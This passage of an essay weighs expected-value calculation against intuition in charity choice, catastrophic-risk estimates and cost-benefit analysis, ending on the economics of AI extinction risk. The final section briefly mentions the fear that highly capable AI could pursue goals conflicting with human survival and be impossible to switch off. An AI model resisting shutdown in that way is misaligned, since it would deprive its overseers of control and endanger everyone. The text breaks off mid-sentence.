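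If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though the donor should expect it to do less good than estimated. The ranking becomes unreliable when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones. Both groups were equally good on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied charities and 200 for the speculative ones.

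A speculative charity came top 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Donors who ignored the speculative charities altogether saved nearly twice as many lives as donors who gave to the best-looking one. The remedy is to multiply each estimate by a factor that depends on how noisy it is:

factor = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true effects)²)

This comes to 0.8 for the well-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity has to look four times as good to rank equally. In the simulation, donors who made this adjustment saved the most lives. Real donors can't make it as precisely, because they never see the true effects and so don't know either spread. GiveWell, which recommends charities, multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13, largely because they rest on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal thinks adjustments like this help but may not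 fully correct for the fact that GiveWell itself selects the highest estimates.

None of this favours gut feeling over calculation. Coverage Critic (2019) points out that someone who chooses the charity that feels most promising is also picking the highest of several noisy estimates.

The errors can be very large when evidence is scarce. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated a researcher who estimates the chance that each of 100 threats will wipe out humanity, typically with an error of up to a factor of 100 in either direction. The median overestimate for the threat with the highest estimate was about 60,000-fold. This is roughly as expected, since the largest of 100 such errors is usually around 100,000-fold. With ten threats, the overestimate was about 1,000-fold.

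The simulation assumes that most threats have a true probability close to one in ten million, and nobody knows whether that is right, so it doesn't show that any actual threat is overestimated by that much. It still gives researchers a reason to lower their estimate of whichever threat ranks highest, and to lower it more if the evidence is thin.

### Weighing an estimate against prior belief

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder and the author of its 2011 post, gives a more general argument against taking estimates literally. Anyone who reads that a charity is astonishingly effective already has some idea of how much good charities do. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, combines this prior belief with the new estimate. If both have bell-shaped (normal) distributions, the result is an average that gives more weight to whichever is more precise:

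adjusted value = (m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

Here m is the mean of the prior and s its standard deviation, while e is the estimate and t the standard deviation of its error. Suppose a donor thinks that charities do 10 units of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A rough calculation gives one charity a value of 1,000, with an error whose standard deviation is also 1,000. The adjusted value is 0.101 / 0.010001, or about 10.1, so an estimate a hundred times the prior mean raises the donor's expected value by only about 1%.

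If the error is always as large as the estimate, bigger claims have less effect:

| Estimate, with an error of the same size | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0001 |

A common way of being cautious is to assume that an estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless and multiply it by 0.0001. An estimate of a trillion would still be 100 million after that discount, and a person could always overcome the discount by naming a larger number. Under Karnofsky's formula, by contrast, naming a larger number weakens their case.

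Karnofsky presents this as an objection to deciding by explicit expected-value formulas. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in a comment on GiveWell's post that it is an objection to calculating expected value badly. A correct calculation includes the prior, so a donor can accept the argument and still choose the option with the highest expected value. Ord is right about the theory, but Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, answered that explicit calculations may be too difficult to be reliable even if expected value is the right goal. He compared such calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth.

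### The shape of the prior, and who chooses it

The adjustment depends heavily on the bell curve, whose very thin tails make extreme values almost impossible. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, the chance that a charity is truly worth 1,000 or more is about 1 in 10^2,130, and nobody knows enough about charities to be that sure.

The formula gives strange results when the evidence is good. Suppose a careful study puts a charity's value at 1,000 with an error of only 100. The formula reduces this to 19.8, which would mean the study was off by nearly ten times its typical error. Now suppose the donor allows a one-in-a-million chance that the charity belongs to a rare group worth about 1,000 each. The donor should then conclude from the same study that the charity is worth almost exactly 1,000. The rough calculation, with its error of 1,000, still leaves the donor's estimate at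 about 10.1. So Karnofsky's advice about rough guesses doesn't depend on tails quite as thin as his formula assumes, but the formula can lead donors to wrongly dismiss solid evidence of an exceptional opportunity.

His reply to Pascal's mugger also depends mostly on thin tails. If the chance that an act is worth X falls only in proportion to X, a claim ten times as large is ten times less likely but worth ten times as much, so its expected value is the same. Ord objected that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is the right prior for the mugger.

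Even people who agree about the shape of the prior can disagree about its width. A commenter, David Barry, considered an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, save a life for $100. He assumed that the estimate describes a charity in about the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical charity needs about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of ten, it needs about $260. Barry thought GiveWell believed in something like the wider spread, and Giving What We Can, an organisation that then also recommended charities, in something like the narrower one.

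Karnofsky writes that he can't usefully state his own prior. He trusts his intuition to combine more information than he could list, but admits that this can be an excuse for believing what one wants. A prior can also mislead a donor choosing between large projects. If it is based on the ordinary good deeds of one lifetime, it contains no examples of helping millions of people, so it would count heavily against even an accurate estimate of the benefits of eradicating smallpox. The donor would then be rejecting large numbers because they are unfamiliar, which is much the same mistake as scope insensitivity.

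### Sequence and cluster thinking

Karnofsky later distinguished two ways of reasoning about such decisions. In sequence thinking, a person builds one chain of argument, makes a best guess at each step, multiplies the guesses and acts on the result. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a cost estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of each according to its reliability.

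Cluster thinkers give a shaky argument that improving animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* adds that cluster thinkers should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. Someone who simply follows expected value would see no need for extra hesitation after adjusting the probability for that uncertainty.

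Cluster thinking is in effect deliberate scope insensitivity, since beyond some point the person using it stops responding to the size of a claim. This makes sense if larger claims mostly reflect larger errors. But another commenter on Karnofsky's post, Jonah S., argued that the true values of charitable projects probably differ by many orders of magnitude, and that unquantified intuitions often miss this. Limiting the influence of large numbers therefore has the same drawback as splitting money equally among charities, which wastes money when the charities differ by much more than the errors in their estimates.

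### When the calculated risk is too small

Doubts about a model can also make a problem more serious. Suppose a safety report puts the chance that an experiment will destroy the world at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

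A report might put the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in a million, which is a thousand times the calculated risk. If the disaster did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

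Assuming that only 1 argument in 1,000 is flawed probably understates the error rate. By one estimate, between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers deserve retraction. In a sample from two leading journals, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

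The paper's main case is particle colliders, which some people feared could turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One analysis put this risk at less than 2 in a billion per year for a collider at Brookhaven, partly because similar natural collisions have not destroyed the Moon or the stars we can see. The argument has about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. It did overlook that nobody would be alive to notice if such collisions had destroyed the Earth, which makes our survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion.

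The adjustment makes almost no difference to moderate risks, turning 10% into perhaps 10.001%. At the other extreme, it lowers probabilities close to 1. If an engineer calculates that a safeguard has a 1 in 1 million chance of failing, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed and the safeguard useless, the chance of failure is about 1 in 1,000.

The least reliable estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues accept is the hardest to estimate. If that chance is also 1 in a billion, the flaw makes no difference to the risk. For something like dropping a pencil, they say that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. We can't be as confident that they cancel out for a collider that produces new conditions, but the figure of 1 in 1,000 is still only an illustration.

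They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the risk is about 1 in ten million. Karnofsky objected to this move because it can make an extreme claim look conservative. But his formula and theirs both move the estimate towards what a person would believe without the argument. That is usually a modest benefit for a charity, and it may be a risk well above 1 in a billion for a new technology. Uncertainty about a model therefore isn't a general reason to ignore either large benefits or small risks.

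### Three corrections to the value of preventing extinction

Calculations of the value of preventing human extinction involve very large numbers and many assumptions. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that the value of a future depends on how many people live in it and how well they live. He still finds that common estimates are far too high.

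The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the total risk over all future centuries. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives over a billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. That reduction is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of surviving that long, the risk must be below about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many people who stress these risks estimate for this century.

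The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live for a million years, and used three different models of how likely a biological extinction is. Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes. He then assumed that the spending would reduce biological risk only in this century. The table gives the lowest cost in each model:

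| Cost of one extra year of life | Original | With background risk | Also reducing risk only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| Model 2 | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |
| Model 3 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |

The background risk makes each extra year of life about 400 times as expensive, and limiting the effect to this century raises the cost about fivefold again. For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities provide a year of life for about $100. With a 20% risk every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, not 10,000, so preventing one threat mostly leaves people to die from another. A higher overall risk therefore makes reducing any particular risk less valuable, the opposite of what most people would expect.

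The third mistake is to assume that populations will stay near the largest number their environment can support. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the size of the future with a figure of 50 million billion people yet to be born. But birth rates are falling almost everywhere. If they settle at 1.66 children per woman, a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears implies only 20 to 30 billion more births, around two million times fewer.

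Thorstad also tests Christian Tarsney's model, in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a particular investment in preventing extinction beats spending on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on, that threshold falls to about 0.15%.

The main reply to the second correction is that we may be living through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. Thorstad calls this a striking claim and doubts it, but agrees that it would restore much of the value. Even a small chance that it is true makes a large difference. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. A 1% chance that humanity, once it gets through this century, will survive another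 10,000 raises that to about 84.

A similar reply applies to population. A 1% chance that MacAskill's figure is right adds 500 trillion expected lives, far more than the demographic projection gives. Populations of digital minds might also grow in ways that human populations don't. In all these replies, most of the value comes from an unlikely scenario, but a 1% chance is much too large to dismiss just by rejecting fanaticism.

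The corrections also depend on their own assumptions. With a background risk of 1% per century instead of 20%, the second correction alone barely changes the costs in Models 2 and 3. Thorstad suggests that if researchers overlooked three important factors, they have probably overlooked others. Some of those could raise the value of preventing extinction, so it is safest to conclude that nobody knows that value to within several orders of magnitude.

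### When "this cannot be right" is evidence

Someone who read that the biological programme would provide a year of life for 12.5 cents might have thought this couldn't be right. That reaction would have been useful, though Thorstad needed more arithmetic to find out what was wrong and how large the error was. Karnofsky treats such reactions as a warning that a conclusion is far outside his prior. He also reports that the more GiveWell examines a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it finds. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* mentions major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid.

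An evaluator's disbelief is evidence of a mistake only if she feels it more often when a calculation is flawed than when it is sound. Suppose 30% of calculations contain a serious mistake, and an experienced evaluator disbelieves the results of 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. When she disbelieves a result, the chance of a mistake rises from 30% to 63%. But if she is reacting only to size, and disbelieves 80% of very large results whether or not the calculations are sound, the chance stays at 30%.

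Shrinking the numbers, as with the Repugnant Conclusion, can help to show whether the disbelief is about the price or the number of people. If a programme to protect a single town were said to provide years of life for 12.5 cents each, anyone who knew what health programmes cost would still be suspicious, so the disbelief is about the price.

How much disbelief counts against an estimate also depends on how many ways the estimate could be wrong. Someone may feel that saving 200,000 birds can't be a hundred times as good as saving 2,000. If each bird's life is worth the same, the calculation has only one step and no room for a modelling mistake. The person can dispute that premise, but the feeling by itself is much more likely to be numbness to large numbers. The valuation of the biological programme depends on guesses about the chance of an attack, the effect of the money and the next million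 years, so there are many more possible mistakes that could explain someone's disbelief.

Disbelief is a good reason to check a calculation, and to delay an irreversible decision while someone does, but it doesn't provide a replacement figure. A donor who thinks 12.5 cents is absurd has no more reason to choose $50 than $60,000. If people who would like to find a mistake check repeatedly and find none, the suspicion should gradually count for less.

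The lack of any such reaction is weak evidence that a calculation is sound. Risks of 1 in a billion and 1 in a million both feel negligible, so an official who reads a reassuring safety report will probably notice nothing wrong even if the true risk is a thousand times higher than the reported figure.

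## When does cost-benefit analysis do better than intuitive judgement?

Governments and charities have compared the costs and benefits of saving lives for decades, so we can look at how well the method has worked. In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst assigns a monetary value to a policy's good and bad effects, adjusts for how likely they are and when they will happen, and recommends the policy if the benefits exceed the costs. In a cost-effectiveness analysis, the analyst measures benefits in a unit such as years of life and compares how much each policy costs per unit.

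### Pricing a small cut in a large risk

For a rare disaster, the analyst needs to know how much a policy would lower the disaster's probability, how many people the disaster would kill, what a life is worth in money, what the policy costs and how much to discount later benefits. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley work through an example in which the United States spends up to $400 billion over ten years on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and use deliberately cautious figures.

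| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance that a given American dies if one happens | 5 in 9 |
| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value of each life | $7 million |
| Benefit before discounting | $1.27 trillion |
| Benefit after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost | $400 billion |

The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life", based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death among them on average. American agencies mostly infer the figure from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The discount rate reflects what the money could earn elsewhere and people's preference for having benefits sooner.

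The choice is easier to think about per person. The package costs each American about $1,200 and lowers their chance of dying by about 1 in 1,800. Many people could form a sensible view about that trade, but hardly anyone has a useful intuition about a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of losing five billion lives.

### Differences that nobody notices

Sunstein argues in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the best defence of cost-benefit analysis is psychological, whereas economists usually defend it as a way to avoid inefficiency. People react to vivid dangers, become alarmed because others are, judge cases in isolation, and notice a policy's benefits but overlook its costs. An official who has to write down every cost and benefit is less likely to make these mistakes.

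*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) provides the best-known evidence that something was going wrong. It used published analyses to compare the cost per year of life saved for 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States. Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical interventions, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. At those medians, the money needed to save one year of life by controlling toxins would save about 147 years through medical interventions.

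Each of these measures might seem worthwhile to the people considering it, and nobody could see the gap without a common unit. But the study covered interventions that someone had analysed, whether or not anyone carried them out, so we can't use it to work out how much money the country wasted. It also counted only years of life, which leaves out a toxin rule's other benefits, such as cleaner rivers and less suffering from nonfatal illness. Those benefits may be large, though they would have to be worth well over a hundred times as much as the lives saved to close the gap between the medians.

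People may choose badly even when they accept the right principle. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) asked 41 people in Vienna to imagine distributing food aid in an African village. Most preferred a plan under which aid rises in proportion to the number of hungry people. The same participants then chose between a project that would feed 102 of 115 starving people and one that would feed 105 of 247. Two-thirds of those who answered chose the first, which feeds three fewer people but a much larger share of the group.

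The study is small, and a difference of three lives in about a hundred is easy to overlook. But it illustrates why an organisation might want a procedure as well as a principle. People who had to write down how many each option would feed, 102 or 105, and then choose the larger number would not make this mistake by accident.

The paper's other example is weaker. In 2010, donors gave over $3 billion after the earthquake in Haiti, which affected about three million people, and $2.2 billion after the floods in Pakistan, which affected about 20 million. Donors therefore gave roughly nine times as much per affected person in Haiti. But the earthquake killed far more people than the floods, and Dickert and colleagues acknowledge that aid may have been easier to deliver in Pakistan. The number of people affected is therefore a poor measure of how much money should have gone to each disaster.

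Sunstein's defence also supports only part of the method. Collecting figures corrects false beliefs about how large a risk is and what it costs to reduce, but that doesn't mean the analyst should value the reduction at whatever people would pay for it. If people would pay too much to avoid a danger because it is vivid, an analysis that uses their willingness to pay will also overvalue avoiding it.

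### How GiveWell's forecasts turned out

GiveWell relies on calculation more than most organisations do and has begun to publish checks of its own forecasts. It calls cost-effectiveness estimates the most important input into its grants, but describes them as "extremely rough". When two programmes have similar estimates, it relies heavily on other factors, such as an organisation's track record.

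GiveWell's unit of value is doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year, which costs a little over $300 in cash. Since May 2026, GiveWell has looked for programmes that do at least six times as much good per dollar as giving the cash. In an earlier explanation of GiveWell's methods, Arjmand valued preventing a death at roughly 100 of these units. At that value, a programme that only prevented deaths would have to prevent each one for about $5,600 or less to meet the threshold. The threshold was eight times in 2025, and GiveWell lowers it when it expects to have more money to give.

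In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, staff compare four past grants with what they had expected:

| Grant | What GiveWell found |
|---|---|
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination in Nigeria | About twice as cost-effective as forecast |
| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About a third as many users as forecast |
| Mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | About as cost-effective as forecast |
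| Advice to Tanzania's government on treating pneumonia | Supplies of the medicine rose, but the government was already working on this |

GiveWell chose these examples for a webinar, so they may not be typical. Still, errors by a factor of two or three are tolerable when one programme can save a life for $5,000 and another needs $50,000. Arjmand says the estimates are meant to detect this kind of difference. With errors that large, it is pointless to argue about whether a programme is nine or eleven times as good as cash.

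Some errors have been much larger. GiveWell found problems in a prominent source of aid estimates, including a figure that was wrong by a factor of about 100. Giving people money is among the simplest forms of aid, but GiveWell now thinks a well-known cash transfer programme does three or four times as much good as it used to believe.

People could check these estimates and find the mistakes, whereas a donor's feeling that clean water is a good cause would have given them nothing to check. The chlorine forecast included a figure for how many people would use the dispensers. When a separate study in Kenya found far less chlorine in people's water than routine monitoring had suggested, GiveWell and the charity commissioned surveys in Uganda and Malawi, and GiveWell then stopped funding the programme.

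### What a price leaves out

Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, reject the claim that cost-benefit analysis improves environmental policy. They call the method "deeply flawed" and think it repeatedly produces biased results. They object to putting prices on life, health and nature, to discounting harms in the distant future, and to adding up benefits without asking who receives them. They also doubt that the calculations are as objective and open as supporters believe, since few citizens can follow them.

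At a discount rate of 7% a year, one death today counts as much as 29 deaths in fifty years. At 3%, it counts as much as about four. This is a serious problem when assessing rules on chemicals that cause cancer decades after exposure. A person may reasonably prefer to have money sooner, but it is hard to see why a death should matter less because the victim is now a child and will die at sixty.

The objection about fairness is harder to answer with a better number. Suppose a factory can save $10 million by releasing a chemical that will kill one person in the poor neighbourhood next door. If the analysis values a life at $7 million, the release passes the test. Supporters can reply that the gains could compensate the neighbours, but the analysis doesn't require anyone to pay them. People who think the factory has no right to impose the risk aren't making an arithmetical mistake. If a life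 were valued at $11 million, the release would fail the test, but that wouldn't address their complaint.

Another difficulty is that many prices for nature come from surveys like the one about birds and oil ponds. In a 2012 article subtitled "From Dubious to Hopeless", the economist Jerry Hausman argued that people in these surveys overstate what they would pay, demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and give answers that vary too little with quantity. His criticism applies more to the value of a lake than to the value of a life, which American agencies estimate from wages. Those estimates can also be wrong, because workers may not know how dangerous a job is or may have no better offer.

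Leaving an effect out of the calculation can be worse than pricing it badly, because an omitted effect counts as zero in the total. An analyst can avoid both problems by reporting the dollar total alongside the effects that can't be priced well, and leaving the final comparison to an official who can be held responsible for it. The result is less precise, but readers can see which part of it depends on judgement.

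### Oregon's list

Around 1990, Oregon planned to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. A state commission had to rank treatments by priority. According to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007), the commission found no earlier example in the world to copy, so it used a formula that compared cost with benefit to rank them.

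The first list put capping a damaged tooth just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. After an outcry, the commission abandoned the formula as its main guide. It ranked broad categories of treatment instead, from those that prevent death and lead to full recovery to those that barely improve life, and then adjusted the order by judgement.

Critics have disagreed about whether the method or the data was to blame. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the lists with the state's own cost-effectiveness data and with published estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. The 1990 list had a correlation of 0.99 with the state's data but −0.08 with the published estimates. The commission had therefore followed its formula faithfully, but with data that bore almost no relation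 to the published estimates. The three later lists, which relied more on judgement, had correlations of 0.24 to 0.39 with those estimates. By abandoning the formula, Oregon had moved slightly closer to what a good cost-effectiveness analysis would have recommended.

Part of the trouble was how Oregon measured benefit. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a 1992 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes telephone interviews in which 1,001 residents rated 23 symptoms and six limits on daily life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The residents did not have to say how many people with one symptom they would leave untreated to cure one person with another.

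The survey was based on an earlier one from San Diego, whose scale shows what can go wrong. Full health scores 1, and each problem subtracts something. Wearing glasses subtracts 0.101, while having a missing, deformed, paralysed or broken limb subtracts 0.333, before any further deduction for trouble moving or working. By these numbers, freeing four people from their glasses does more good than restoring one person's hand. The people who gave the ratings probably did not believe that. They were placing each description on a scale, and a formula then treated the positions as rates for trading one health problem against another.

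These failures came from using intuitive ratings in a calculation they weren't suited to, which suggests that better questions would have helped. As alternatives, the report mentions asking people how many years of life they would give up, or what gamble they would accept, to be healthier. Both questions make people face a trade-off, but they require long interviews with trained staff.

Better data wouldn't necessarily have fixed the list, though. Suppose a tooth cap costs $40 and an operation costs $4,000. If the cap does slightly more than a hundredth as much good as the operation, it will rank higher even if the figures are accurate. The formula in effect compares one operation with a hundred tooth caps. Someone who adds up all harms can accept the result, but under Voorhoeve's rule toothache isn't relevant when a life is at stake. Bad data can explain why the list as a whole looked so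 strange, but whether treating teeth should rank above saving lives is also a moral question, which a survey of symptoms couldn't settle.

### Spending on catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. Their argument doesn't depend on the value of future generations. They calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Those benefits alone are worth $517 billion, more than the proposed preventive measures would cost. They think the measures are more likely to cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points than by 0.1. With a 0.5-point cut, a central value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are about 20 times the costs.

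Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because that one would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept. Thorstad's corrections don't affect their argument, since they concern the value of the distant future, and it doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. They combine Toby Ord's published estimates to put the risk of a global catastrophe from these three sources at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade.

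The weakest figure is the 0.1-point cut in risk. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that might be ours, given what we know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They find this plausible, but it is an intuitive judgement about something nobody has experience of, and the whole conclusion depends on it. On their cautious figures, the package must cut the risk by about 0.06 points to break even. A cut of 0.01 points would fail the cost-benefit test even with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate.

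The record of cost-benefit analysis provides little evidence of how well it handles catastrophes or extreme uncertainty. Sunstein (2013), in *The real world of cost-benefit analysis*, observes that government analysts usually don't face either, and tend to fall back on standard methods when they do. Success in comparing road barriers, where officials can count crashes before and after, doesn't show that the same method works for nuclear war.

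Shulman and Thornley have a stronger argument about pandemics. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Lowering that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, and they expect the measures they propose to cost less. One event per century is a very small sample, and they still have to guess how well the measures would work. But they don't have to estimate the chance that a disease will kill billions, so there is much less to get wrong.

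The choice of discount rate matters less than these guesses. American guidance lowered the main rate to 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the earlier rates of 3% and 7% in 2025. Using 2% instead of 7% would raise the benefit in the cautious calculation from $646 billion to about $1 trillion, while a cut of 0.5 points is fifty times as large as a cut of 0.01 points.

Some protections, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to how much citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. This respects voters, but the bird survey suggests that people might offer the same $5 for one refuge or for fifty. Their answers could therefore set a budget but would be little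 help in deciding how many refuges to build.

### Using both

The simplest way to combine the two is to let intuition set the values and calculation supply the quantities. GiveWell does roughly this when it decides how preventing a death compares with raising someone's income, then estimates how many deaths a programme prevents. This suits choices where people broadly agree about what matters but the facts are hard to judge by feel, such as choosing between malaria nets and vaccines. The values should come from trade-offs that people can picture, and someone should check what those values imply before anyone acts on them. Oregon's commission checked this only after it had produced a list.

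Other decisions call for firm rules that a calculation may not override. Although Yudkowsky insists on multiplying, he argued for such rules in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that people evolved to seek power while believing they would use it for everyone's benefit. Someone who calculates that the world would be better if they seized control should therefore suspect the calculation, and is safer following a rule against seizing control. This is an argument from consequences, so it doesn't require giving up expected value as the standard of what is best.

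Such rules are most useful when the person calculating stands to gain, when the plan depends on secrecy or deceit, or when nobody could undo the harm. They will sometimes forbid an act that would have done more good, but they are still worth following if people wrongly think they have found an exception much more often than they correctly identify one. A health official choosing between two vaccines has little to gain personally and no promise to break, so she has no reason on these grounds to distrust her calculations.

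A third approach, worldview diversification, deals with disagreement about the values themselves. Data can't establish how a hen's suffering compares with a child's, or how much it matters that future people exist. If a funder's expected-value calculation includes a guess at how to weigh animals against people, that one number can send the entire budget to animals, or none of it. Under worldview diversification, which Karnofsky set out in 2016, the funder instead divides its money among several plausible moral outlooks and tries to do as much good as possible within each. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where he developed the idea, compares grants within each cause by expected impact per dollar and uses different methods for different kinds of work.

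Dividing the money means that part of the budget will be badly spent by the standards of any one outlook, and no formula determines the shares. Division makes sense for a large foundation that is seriously unsure about its values and would find fewer good opportunities if it put everything into one cause. A donor has much less reason to divide her money if she is sure she wants to prevent children's deaths and only needs to find out which charity prevents the most.

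## What does the dispute imply for the risk of AI catastrophe?

Many of the people who favor expected-value calculation over moral intuition worry that AI will kill everyone. They fear that systems more capable than people could end up with goals that conflict with human survival, and that nobody could then switch them off. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people think about extinction differently from ordinary deaths. Everyone treats the Second World War, which killed about 60 million people, as a horror, but he thinks that at 500 million deaths, or at extinction, people switch to a "separate magisterium" of myth and films. People who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive, and people who would be outraged by a plan to destroy Paris calmly discuss an extinction that would kill everyone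 there too.

This goes further than scope insensitivity. If concern only stopped growing as the death toll rose, extinction would still feel at least as bad as a world war. Yudkowsky calls his claim "only an anecdotal observation", and it can't be true of everyone, since the people Schubert and colleagues later surveyed thought humanity should prevent its extinction.

He also has a more ordinary explanation for why so few people act. In a 1969 experiment, smoke came under a door into a room. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but people sitting with two others who deliberately ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. They were taking their cue from the others. Someone who hears about AI risk and sees nobody else alarmed may be doing the same, and calculating expected value wouldn't help with that.

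In the chapter, Yudkowsky also gives a warning that applies to his own side. He says that anyone who accuses an opponent of bias should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong, because we can't learn from psychology how fast a technology will improve. Someone could feel nothing about eight billion deaths and still be right that AI won't cause them.

### Eight billion people and $10 billion

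The basic calculation can be done by counting only people alive today. Suppose a $10 billion programme lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 8 million lives in expectation, for $1,250 each. A life-saving programme meets GiveWell's threshold at about $5,600 per life, more than four times as much. But if the AI programme lowers the chance by only 1 in 100 million, it saves 80 lives in expectation, for $125 million each, and almost any health programme would be a better use of the money.

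| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $125 million |

The verdict on the programme depends on its effect, not on anyone's feeling for billions of people. Someone who multiplies correctly but misjudges the effect by a factor of 100,000 will do no better than someone who relies on feeling. Insensitivity to scale is a problem here too, but mostly when people judge small probabilities.

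The cut in risk needed to justify the spending depends on what else the money could do. A donor who could save lives for $5,600 each needs a cut of about 1 in 4,500. The American government, if it will pay $10 million per life and counts only its 340 million people, needs a cut of about 1 in 340,000. A programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 would therefore be worth funding for the government but not for the donor.

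Most philosophical objections to multiplying have little force in this case. Everyone faces the same harm, so the calculation doesn't let many minor harms, such as headaches, outweigh a death. Risk aversion about how the world turns out favours the programme, and Thorstad's corrections don't apply, because the calculation counts only people now alive. The main exception is the ex ante version of limited aggregation, which might still favour one patient who is certain to die without treatment.

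### Is this a case of tiny probabilities?

The cut in risk is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the share of catastrophes the programme would prevent. If the chance is 10%, the programme must prevent one in a hundred to achieve the 0.1-point cut, but if the chance is only 0.1%, it must prevent them all. A high chance of catastrophe doesn't guarantee a large cut. Someone who thinks disaster is 95% likely, because nobody knows how to build a safe system, may expect another $10 billion of research to achieve very little.

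The chance of catastrophe can be split up further. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write it as

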